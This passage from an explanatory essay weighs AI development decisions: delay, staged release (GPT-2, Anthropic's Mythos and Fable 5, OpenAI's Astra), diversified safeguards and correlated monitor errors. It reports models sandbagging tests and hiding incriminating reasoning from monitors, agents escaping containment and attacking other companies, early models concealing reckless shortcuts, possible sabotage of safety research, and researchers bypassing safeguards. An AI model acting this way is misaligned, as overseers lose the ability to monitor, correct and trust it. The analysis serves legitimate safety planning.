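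Testing a dangerous AI system could itself cause the disaster. Suppose that in the running example, testing an unsafe system sets off the catastrophe half the time. Testing first would then be worth 80 − 690*p*, and it would be the best choice only when *p* is between about 4.9% and 11.6%. Above that range, a developer should not run the test until it has found a safer way to do so.

### Bostrom's surgery comparison

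Waiting can also be deadly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) objects to comparing the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette. He prefers to compare it to a risky operation that a patient with severe heart disease is considering. The operation could kill the patient at once or add many years of healthy life. The patient could wait for a better surgeon but might die in the meantime.

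Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now. He assumes they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine permanently gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. Launching at once then raises life expectancy as long as the chance of failure is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the chance of failure would have to be below 33%.

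The 97% comes from the same break-even formula as the 9.1% in the running example. Success gains 1,360 years and failure loses 40, so the break-even probability is 1,360/1,400. In the running example the loss is ten times the gain, while in Bostrom's the gain is 34 times the loss. Two people who agree on the chance of disaster could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they assume different gains and losses.

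Bostrom then lets people wait while safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Solving his model shows that they should launch when the risk has fallen to

*P*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + λ)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, 1/40, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400, and λ is the rate at which the risk shrinks. If the risk falls by 10% a year, λ is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and *P*\* is about 19%. People should wait until the risk falls to that level, or launch at once if it is already lower.

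| Fall in risk per year | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The working paper gives 14.3 years instead of 31 in the top row, an error a reader found by recoding the model.) Waits are short when safety work is very fast, because the work is soon done. Unless the starting risk is extreme, waits are also short when safety work is very slow, because waiting then achieves little.

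Other assumptions also change the best wait, but by less. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the wait drops to 6.7 years. It goes back up to 8.4 years if extra years also matter less to people who already expect a long life.

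Safety work may also go faster once the dangerous system exists and researchers can study it. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months, 25% for the next year and 5% for the five years after that. The best pause before launch is then 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and pausing just before using it fully.

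He also considers people who don't know the starting risk and learn about it from imperfect tests. Tests lengthened the average wait in the scenario above from 3.9 to about 5 years. In another, where safety work stayed productive for longer, they shortened it from 6.3 to 4.2 years. With tests, people launch earlier when a system keeps passing and later when it keeps failing, rather than on a date fixed in advance.

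### Objections to Bostrom's model

Most objections concern what the model counts. Jan Kulveit, commenting on the paper, argued that it leaves out patients' preferences that years of healthy life do not capture, such as wanting their children to have happy lives and not wanting the world to end. Other readers pointed out that a failed operation kills one patient, who chose the risk, while a failed superintelligence would kill everyone and prevent future generations. Oliver Habryka added that earlier generations who followed the same reasoning would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably be extinct by now.

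Bostrom replied that he considers this moral view worth examining as one part of a fuller view, but not correct overall. He also thinks governments in practice come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing the interests of everyone who might ever live.

A small concern for future people makes the wait much longer. The reader who recoded the model asked what would happen if people gave up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. That would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%, and the people who waited could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

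Some readers doubted that superintelligence is the only way to live much longer. If ordinary medicine could also greatly reduce the death rate, fewer people would die during a pause. Bostrom accepts this and works through a case in which the death rate falls to 1/1,400 before launch. With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause in his first scenario rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 years if people discount the future less. He models the speed of safety work in detail but doesn't estimate how likely such a medical breakthrough is.

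Another complaint about the 97% figure was that an average does not distinguish between a 97% chance that everyone dies and a certainty that 97% of people die so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Few people would accept the second bargain. Bostrom answered that his simplest model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. That is a fair defence of the model, but it also means that nobody should use the figure as an argument for launching.

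### Gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that spreads through an economy sector by sector while society learns how dangerous it is. In Bostrom's model, people instead choose a launch date. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and then speeding up. A slow start exposes fewer sectors to harm that may be hard to undo, and later adoption can draw on what society has learned by then.

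Acemoglu and Lensman also find that society should sometimes adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. This can happen if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, because each sector that adopts it then has more to lose. Tewari reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In his model, a firm holds back because today's systems will soon be out of date, and it would have no reason to do so if it could upgrade them freely. Upgrading would not help the society in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, because the more productive technology is also more harmful.

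Companies left to themselves would adopt AI too quickly if they did not bear the harm they cause to others. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the two economists favour a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular sectors. Their conclusion applies best to harms that grow with the number of sectors using AI. Keeping AI out of hospitals and banks would do little to prevent a single system from escaping from a laboratory.

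### What delay costs

In the running example, a delay means a loss of 10, which has to include several kinds of harm. One is the benefits people miss during the delay. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year. Superintelligence would not have saved all of them, but if it could save even a tenth, a year's delay would mean about six million preventable deaths.

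During a delay, war or an engineered disease could cause a catastrophe that a safe superintelligence might have helped to prevent. AI systems already in use could make some of these dangers worse. If such dangers lowered the value of not proceeding in the running example from 0 to −50, going ahead untested would break even at a 13.6% chance that the system is unsafe, up from 9.1%.

A pause can also make later progress more abrupt. If companies stop training larger models but keep buying chips and improving their methods, they accumulate computing power that they could use all at once when the pause ends. Suppose the computing power available for a training run doubles every year. The first run after a three-year pause could then be eight times as large as the last one before it, and developers would have had no chance to learn from training models of intermediate sizes.

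Bostrom also lists political risks of pausing. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it matters. A temporary ban might become permanent, or governments might exempt military projects, which could then develop AI with less public oversight. Uncertainty about future rules can do harm as well. Gans cites research that found a 35% drop in medical implant patents after it became possible that the law would extend product liability.

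One reader objected that many of the drawbacks on Bostrom's list come from pauses that fail. A successful pause, in this reader's view, would also cover chips and methods, and would end only when people agreed it was safe to continue. This resolves the worry about idle computing power for a worldwide agreement, but not for a company that pauses on its own, because it cannot stop others from making better chips.

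### What to do with the extra time

Whether a delay is worth these drawbacks depends on what people do during it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says the question about proposals to pause AI, including the well-known one of 2023, was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or hacking, so researchers had little to study. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

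By September 2026 he had changed his mind. Current models could do all of those things, and he called them "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He also thought progress had become much faster since the summer because AI was playing a larger part in building its successors. The agents that got loose inside OpenAI and attacked other companies worried him too, because more capable agents with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage. He now believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment research. He wants to slow progress rather than stop it, so developers would still produce new models to study.

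Amodei's change of mind fits the theory of option value. On his account, developers who paused in 2023 would have lost time and learned almost nothing. But he also argues that more time would let the public debate how society should use AI, and a pause in 2023 would have allowed time for that too.

In the running example, suppose each year of waiting reduces the project's value by 10 and the developer intends to go ahead untested afterwards. The value of going ahead rises by 11 for every percentage point that *p* falls, so another year is worthwhile only if it lowers *p* by more than about 0.9 percentage points. If *p* starts at 20% and halves every year, the developer should wait four years, which raises the project's value from −120 to about +46. If *p* falls by only a twentieth each year, no length of delay makes the project worthwhile.

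Amodei's claim that a year or two would help therefore depends on how fast alignment research can reduce *p*. Yudkowsky, who expects the worst faults to appear only in much more capable systems, would say that studying current models reduces *p* very little.

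## Staged deployment

Some faults appear only when people use a system, so a developer that keeps its model in the laboratory may learn little about them, however long it waits. *Staged deployment* means releasing a system in steps, with limited exposure at each one. A few people use the system first, and the developer watches what happens before deciding whether to give more people access.

### What makes a stage genuine

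A step is a genuine stage if it limits the possible loss, gives the developer information about the next step, and can still be reversed. Suppose a company with a million customers offers an AI agent that can run computer networks to 1% of its customers, then to 10%, then to everyone.

The small first step doesn't limit the loss if a single customer could do all the damage the company fears. If one customer in a thousand is malicious, the first 10,000 will include about ten. The company learns nothing useful from the step if those first customers only use the agent to sort email, or if it will take the next step before anyone has read the logs. The company can't reverse the step if it has let customers download the model, or if customers have dismissed the engineers who used to run their networks.

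Suppose the developer in the running example first releases the system to a tenth of its users, and the delay reduces the value of the outcome by 10. An unsafe system does a tenth of the damage at this step, and the developer has an 80% chance of noticing and withdrawing it. With no false alarms, a safe system is worth 100 − 10 = 90 and an unsafe one is worth 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × (−1,000) − 10 = −290. If the system has a 10% chance of being unsafe, staged release is worth +52, while releasing to everyone at once is worth −10. The probability of an unsafe system at which release breaks even rises from 9.1% to about 23.7%.

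The gain from staged deployment disappears if any one of the three tests fails. If the first step can do the full damage, or the developer doesn't notice the problem, or the developer can't withdraw the system, the loss from an unsafe system is 1,010. The project is then worth −20, less than releasing to everyone at once, because the delay adds to the loss and brings no benefit.

### GPT-2 in 2019

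In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a page or more of coherent text. It released only a version with 124 million parameters at first, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It then released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers called the decision to withhold the full model a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

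Anyone could download each published version, and selected researchers had early access to the larger ones to look for problems before public release. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and the small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

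OpenAI based each step only partly on these findings. Holding the model back also protected people less as other developers became able to build similar ones. In May, OpenAI argued that many others could already train a model as capable as the one it was about to publish. It reported that by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. By November, other developers had published larger models, and OpenAI completed its plan partly to give the field an example of a full staged release.

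OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with weaker versions. It could not retrieve a version once people had downloaded it, but it could still decide at each stage not to publish the next, which limited the potential harm. The versions differed mainly in size, so experience with one was a fair guide to the next. However, GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, so its release is weak evidence of how well staged deployment works for a dangerous model.

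### Anthropic's Mythos models

Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Mythos*, contrasts OpenAI's general caution over GPT-2 with the specific danger that led Anthropic to hold back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Without human help, the model could find and exploit *zero-days* (flaws that a program's makers don't know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

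| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models | What led to the step |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic staff (early Mythos Preview) | The model passed a 24-hour review of its behaviour |
| 7 April | About 50 partners (Mythos Preview) | Tests revealed the model's hacking ability |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, once they met security requirements | Anthropic had worked with the first partners for several weeks |
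| 9 June | The public (Fable 5) and partners (Mythos 5) | Anthropic judged its new safeguards strong enough |
| 12 June | No customers (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | The US government restricted access |
| 1 July | The public (Fable 5) and some US organisations (Mythos 5) | The government lifted its restrictions |

Anthropic's page *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the programme's first partners. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Anthropic learned that finding flaws was no longer the slow part, and moved its support towards checking, disclosing and fixing them. This stage could also make the next one safer, because attackers could not later exploit the flaws the partners had fixed.

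The partners' experience provided much less evidence about whether safeguards for the public would work. Anthropic monitored the partners' requests but did not block any, so that they could work freely, and vetted defenders had little reason to attack the safeguards anyway. Evidence about the safeguards had to come from separate tests. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards good enough for general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it released Fable 5 and said the model's safeguards were robust enough. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but with separate AI systems called *classifiers* that check for risky requests and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic had been working on these safeguards for months, so the two statements need not conflict, but nobody outside the company could have known how close it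 was to meeting its own condition for release.

The US government restricted access to Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same software flaws the researchers had got Fable 5 to find. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a fix that thousands of hours of testing before the launch had not led to. The classifier blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests.

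(Anthropic also described its rollout of Fable 5 to subscribers as "in stages", but those steps depended on computing capacity and had nothing to do with risk.)

### OpenAI's tiered access to GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had met its *Critical* threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools, such a model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI limited access partly by what people could do with the model:

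- **Advanced cybersecurity work.** A small group of testers came first. They included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, Fortune (2026) reported. Approved defenders would follow through Daybreak Blue, one of two access tiers that OpenAI had introduced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).
- **General use.** A limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme would have Astra first, with paying customers and outside developers following "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The standard version refuses advanced hacking tasks, even to show that a flaw is exploitable, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* explains.

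OpenAI slowed parts of Astra's development to strengthen its safeguards, and released the model once it judged them sufficient, based mostly on tests. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests designed to get past its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's refusal rate, an attacker making 20 independent attempts would still have an 83% chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers, watches for repeated abuse, and monitors the model's reasoning and actions so that it can stop a task.

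Restricting advanced hacking work limits the possible loss if those safeguards hold. The step from Daybreak organisations to paying customers was a weaker stage, because OpenAI had announced it in advance and allowed only days to learn anything. Even that delay annoyed users, and chief executive Sam Altman apologised and promised broader access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. *Path to Astra* gives neither a date for the move to Daybreak Blue nor a test result that would trigger it. If OpenAI had set a condition in advance, it would have been easier to see whether evidence or impatience led to the next step.

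### When early behaviour is a poor guide

A developer can learn about later dangers from early stages only if the model's later behaviour resembles its earlier behaviour. A capable model may behave differently once it has more power or knows that someone is testing it, so a safe model and one waiting for a better chance to cause harm could produce the same clean record. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) quotes one researcher as saying that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

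Some of the necessary abilities already exist. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could deliberately do badly in tests without being caught. It was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. These results concern what Astra can do under instruction, and OpenAI found it less likely overall to break safety rules. But OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested limits what its alignment tests can show.

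But many failures are not strategic. A model that takes reckless shortcuts to finish a task will take them in front of its developers too. Early versions of Mythos Preview occasionally did so during testing and internal use, and in rare cases seemed to hide what they had done. All the severe incidents that Anthropic saw came from versions earlier than the one it gave to partners. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test that offered models a similar opportunity. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra may have passed because OpenAI fixed the fault or because it recognised the test, but GPT-5.6 Sol's result shows that at least some models don't hide such behaviour.

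Both the objection and the reply can be right. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system in the running example is unsafe, and half of that chance comes from systems that would behave well until full release. If the first stage reveals 80% of the other unsafe systems, it reveals 40% of all unsafe systems, and staged release is still worth +16. Staged release is better than not proceeding as long as the first stage reveals more than about 22% of all unsafe systems.

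A clean result is much less reassuring, however, because it lowers the chance that the system is unsafe only to about 6.3%. A developer who ignored strategic behaviour would put it at 2.2%. Five sixths of the remaining risk comes from systems that no similar stage would reveal, so the chance could never fall below about 5.3%, however many clean stages followed. To lower it further, the developer would need another kind of evidence, such as a reliable reading of the model's aims from its internal workings.

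### Exposure before release

Staging may also start too late if it starts at release, because a company's own staff are already using the model. Anthropic's staff had used versions of Mythos Preview for six weeks before any partner received it. According to Mills, people at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios in November 2026 that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

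Internal use involves fewer people, but it can give a model access to far more sensitive systems. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers a model that uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Altered results would be especially harmful to a staged release, because the developer would rely on them when deciding whether to continue.

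A model's good behaviour can increase exposure to risk. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. As staff found the model reliable, they gave it more access and supervised it less often than earlier models.

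Companies have begun to add a check before internal use. Anthropic's first was a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI introduced an alignment check that can block internal use of Astra and similar models. A day is enough to catch crude faults, but Anthropic found some problems in its own safety processes only after staff had started using the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, even if the company does not plan to release it. But the risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only "in some cases".

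Internal use counts as a stage of deployment only if the developer limits what the model can access as well as how many people use it. The developer could first run the model on isolated machines, with no access to the company's training code or safety research, and then give it access to one system at a time. A hundred employees using a model that can only answer questions may create less risk than one employee using a model that can change the company's security settings.

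### What withdrawal can undo

A company can quickly withdraw a *hosted model*, one that runs on computers the company controls, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The order covered only foreign nationals, but the company had to disable both models for all customers because it could not check nationalities in real time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

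OpenAI could not have done this with GPT-2, because it had published the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output.

| After release, can the developer… | Hosted model | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stop further use? | Yes | No, existing copies still work |
| Add a safeguard? | Yes, for every user | Only for users who choose to install it |
| Watch for misuse? | Yes, if it keeps records | Not on other people's computers |
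| Undo harm already done? | No | No |

Some effects of a hosted model can remain after the developer withdraws it. An attacker still knows about any software flaws the model found. A rival that has collected enough of the model's answers can use them to train another model, a practice called *distillation*. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a classifier against distillation because the resulting model might have no safeguards. If someone steals a hosted model's weights, the developer is in the same position as if it had published them.

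Withdrawing a model also does harm. The June order took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to secure their software, and Anthropic objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over what it considered a minor fault. As more people depend on a model, its developer needs stronger evidence of danger to justify switching it off, even if doing so is still possible.

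A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can host the model first, and fix or withdraw it if something goes wrong. But hosting won't reveal everything people could do with the weights. The Middlebury researchers produced extremist propaganda by retraining GPT-2, and a developer would have to try that sort of misuse itself before publishing the weights.

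## What diversification can and cannot protect

A developer that releases a system in stages still stakes everything on that one system. Diversification, or spreading the stakes, protects investors well against the collapse of a single company. Whether it protects against a pivotal event depends on what the failures have in common.

### Markowitz's result

Markowitz pointed out in *Portfolio Selection* (1952) that an investor who cares only about expected return has no reason to diversify and should buy the share with the highest expected return. He rejected that rule because diversification is sensible and most investors practise it. He proposed treating *variance* as a drawback. Variance is the average squared distance between a return and its expected value, and its square root is the standard deviation.

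Suppose an investor divides their money equally among *n* shares. Each share's return has variance σ², and each pair of returns has correlation ρ, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they move in lockstep. The variance of the whole portfolio is

σ²[1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ]

The 1/*n* term comes from each share's own ups and downs, and it shrinks towards zero as the investor buys more shares. The other term comes from shares moving together and approaches ρ, so the variance never falls below ρσ². If the shares differ, the limit is their average covariance (how much pairs of returns vary together), as Krause shows in *Limits to diversification*.

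With a standard deviation of 20% for each share, the portfolio's standard deviation is as follows.

| Number of shares | If the returns are unrelated (ρ = 0) | If ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 12.2% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 11.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 11.0% |

Markowitz's example was a portfolio of sixty railway companies. It is less diversified than a portfolio of the same size that also includes mines, utilities and manufacturers, because railways tend to do badly at the same time.

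Diversification cannot remove the risk of a pivotal event that hits everything. If there is a 1% chance of an event that makes every share worthless, an investor with shares in a thousand companies faces the same 1% risk as an investor with shares in one. Investors could not detect this risk from past prices, because correlations measured in years without the event reflect only ordinary ups and downs.

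Suppose the system in the running example has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and the developer splits the project into ten smaller ones, each worth +10 if it is safe and −100 if it is not. If the projects fail independently, the chance of losing the full 1,000 drops from 10% to one in ten billion. If they all rely on the same training method and so fail together, it stays at 10%. The expected value is −10 in every case, so diversification can't make this a good bet, although it matters a great deal to someone who follows the Kelly rule or fears ruin for other reasons.

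Splitting the project into ten parts also helps only if each part can do no more than a tenth of the damage. If ten independent systems each had a 10% chance of escaping and causing the full loss, the chance that at least one did so would be 65%.

### One failure or one success

Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) distinguished two ways people's contributions to a shared good can combine. How much everyone gets depends on the smallest contribution under a *weakest-link* rule and on the largest under a *best-shot* rule. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the distinction to computer systems, using city walls as an illustration. A single wall of uneven height protects a city only as well as its lowest point, but if the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

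Hirshleifer and Varian wrote about effort, but a similar distinction applies to probabilities. Where one failure ruins everything, more attempts add danger. If each of *n* independent attempts has a chance *h* of ruin, the chance that at least one ends in ruin is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. With five developers at 2% each, this is 9.6%. This calculation holds the 2% fixed, although competition could raise it. Varian finds that a weakest-link system also becomes less reliable as more people join, because its reliability depends on whoever has the least reason to take care.

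Correlation between the developers' failures lowers the total risk in this structure. If all five developers used the same method, and it was either safe for all of them or for none, the total risk would be 2%. Variety among developers therefore does not protect against the risk when any one of them could cause a global catastrophe.

Risk builds up over time in the same way. Fifty successive training runs, each with a 1% risk of ruin, have about a 39% chance of ending in ruin. If the fifty runs are steps in a single project with the running example's payoffs, the developer breaks even only if each run carries a risk of about 0.19%. A developer who judged each run separately might approve them all at 1%, since 1% sounds low.

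The 39% figure applies when the developer knows the risk per run. Suppose instead that the method is equally likely to carry no risk or a 2% risk on every run. The average risk for a single run is still 1%, but the total risk over fifty runs falls to about 32%, because there is a 50% chance that the method is safe no matter how often it is run.

Making more attempts helps when only one needs to succeed. Suppose a developer has five safeguards against a dangerous action by its model, and any one of them can stop it. If each safeguard misses 30% of such actions and the safeguards fail independently, all five miss only 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of them.

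### Common causes

That calculation no longer holds if a single fault, called a *common cause*, can disable all the safeguards. For example, an attacker might steal an administrator's password and switch everything off, or a model might recognise which of its actions the developer can't see. If there is a 5% chance of a common cause, the chance that all five safeguards fail is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0024, or about 5.2%, which is more than twenty times the earlier figure.

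Improving the individual safeguards barely changes this.

| Change to the safeguards | Chance that all of them fail |
|---|---|
| No change | 5.2% |
| Add five more that share the common cause | 5.0% |
| Halve each safeguard's own miss rate to 15% | 5.0% |
| Halve the chance of the common cause | 2.7% |
| Add one safeguard that the common cause cannot disable | 1.6% |

The added safeguard in the last row still misses 30% of dangerous actions. It is no better than the other five, but it fails for different reasons.

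How much a common cause of failure matters depends on the size of the loss. Suppose the system in the running example has a 10% chance of being unsafe. If it is unsafe, it does harm only if all five safeguards fail, and the outcome is worth 0 if they stop it. Going ahead is then worth about +90 without the common cause and +85 with it. If the catastrophe counted as −100,000 instead of −1,000, going ahead would be worth +66 without the common cause and −433 with it.

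Safety engineers call the use of several overlapping protections *defence in depth*. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far it works for alignment methods by asking which conditions could defeat each one. Four of the seven methods they considered were:

- **Human feedback.** People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer.
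- **AI feedback.** Another model does the rating, following written principles.
- **Debate.** Two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering.** Researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.

| Could this condition defeat the method? | Human feedback | AI feedback | Debate | Representation engineering |
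|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI abilities jump or become extreme | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIs collude with one another | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

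A developer that combined human and AI feedback would have two methods with nearly the same weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering share only the weakness in the last row of the table. Dung and Mai describe their ratings as exploratory. They also know of no leading model trained with debate, so the better pair is still mostly theoretical.

### How often AI models fail together

Developers increasingly use AI models to check other models. Using checkers from several companies offers limited protection, because different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.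 More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when different companies had built them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each model was wrong about a third of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. As with the five safeguards, almost all the joint failures came from what the models had in common. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, rather than the 99.99% that independent errors would imply. Some of the errors may have been defensible readings, because the answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed.

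The inverse of the bracket in Markowitz's formula, *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ], measures the overlap by giving the number of independent judges that would average out errors as well as *n* correlated ones. Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so they counted as about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only about 2.6 (1/0.39).

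Stronger models are more accurate, but their errors overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as about 1.4 independent judges. Six leading models counted as 1.9. Adding five much weaker open models raised that to 3.8, but the weaker models made more mistakes. A majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, slightly more than the six but less than the 93.3% of the first three alone.

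A developer could instead investigate whenever any one monitor raises an alarm, without waiting for a majority. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but 15 random guesses at a question with four options would include a correct one 98.7% of the time. Investigating every alarm also means investigating more false ones. If five independent monitors each wrongly flag 5% of harmless actions, the developer has to investigate 23% of all harmless actions.

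These studies measured errors in answering questions and judging text. None tested monitors watching for sabotage. Shared errors could matter more there, because a model trying to avoid detection would look for whatever all its monitors miss.

### Spreading research over methods

If one reliable alignment method would be enough, research has the best-shot structure, and backing several methods can help if they are unlikely to fail together. Suppose each of two methods has a 40% chance of working with a funder's whole budget and a 25% chance with half. Splitting the budget gives a 44% chance that at least one works if their chances are independent. If both depend on the same doubtful assumption, so that they work or fail together, splitting gives only a 25% chance.

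The funder should also put the whole budget into one method when that method is clearly better. If the second method had a 10% chance of success with the whole budget and 6% with half, splitting the budget would lower the overall chance from 40% to about 30%. Markowitz also accepted that one share could be so much better than the rest that an investor should hold only that share.

Dung and Mai argue that funders should often prefer a method with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as existing methods. The example of the sixth safeguard supports this, as long as a developer can use the new method alongside the old ones. Some of the methods with the fewest shared weaknesses would require companies to train models in a completely different way and accept worse performance. Dung and Mai think those may need public funding.

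### Early and late arrival dates

Researchers also have to decide which arrival date to prepare for. Only one date will turn out to be right, so some of the work in a diversified portfolio will come too early or too late.

Toby Ord (2014) observes in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, so specific research done early may address the wrong problem. He thought that such research could easily be worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later. Other work, such as correcting a movement's course and training and recruiting people, is more valuable early on. Research that requires a long series of steps, each building on the last, may also need an early start. If the guess about dates is wrong, money, influence and skilled people hold their value better than specific research because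 they can be redirected.

In 2014 Ord could assume that most of the danger was decades away. In *Broad timelines* (2026), he puts the median date for AI powerful enough to take over the world at 2038, with an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. He recommends preparing for the whole range. For example, a book takes about five years to have much effect. Ord gives a one in five chance that such AI arrives sooner, so writing a book has 80% of the expected value it would have if there were certainly enough time. It is still the best choice if, given enough time, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as the best quick project.

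A commenter on the essay thinks most people should concentrate on early dates instead. They argue that early scenarios are more dangerous and easier to target, because less will have changed. They add that such work remains useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at late dates helps less if AI arrives early. The commenter gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, so a five-year project would have to do twice as much good as a quick one to be worth choosing. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord agreed that work on early dates is more concrete and more neglected, but he still favoured a balanced portfolio.

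### Moral and factual outlooks

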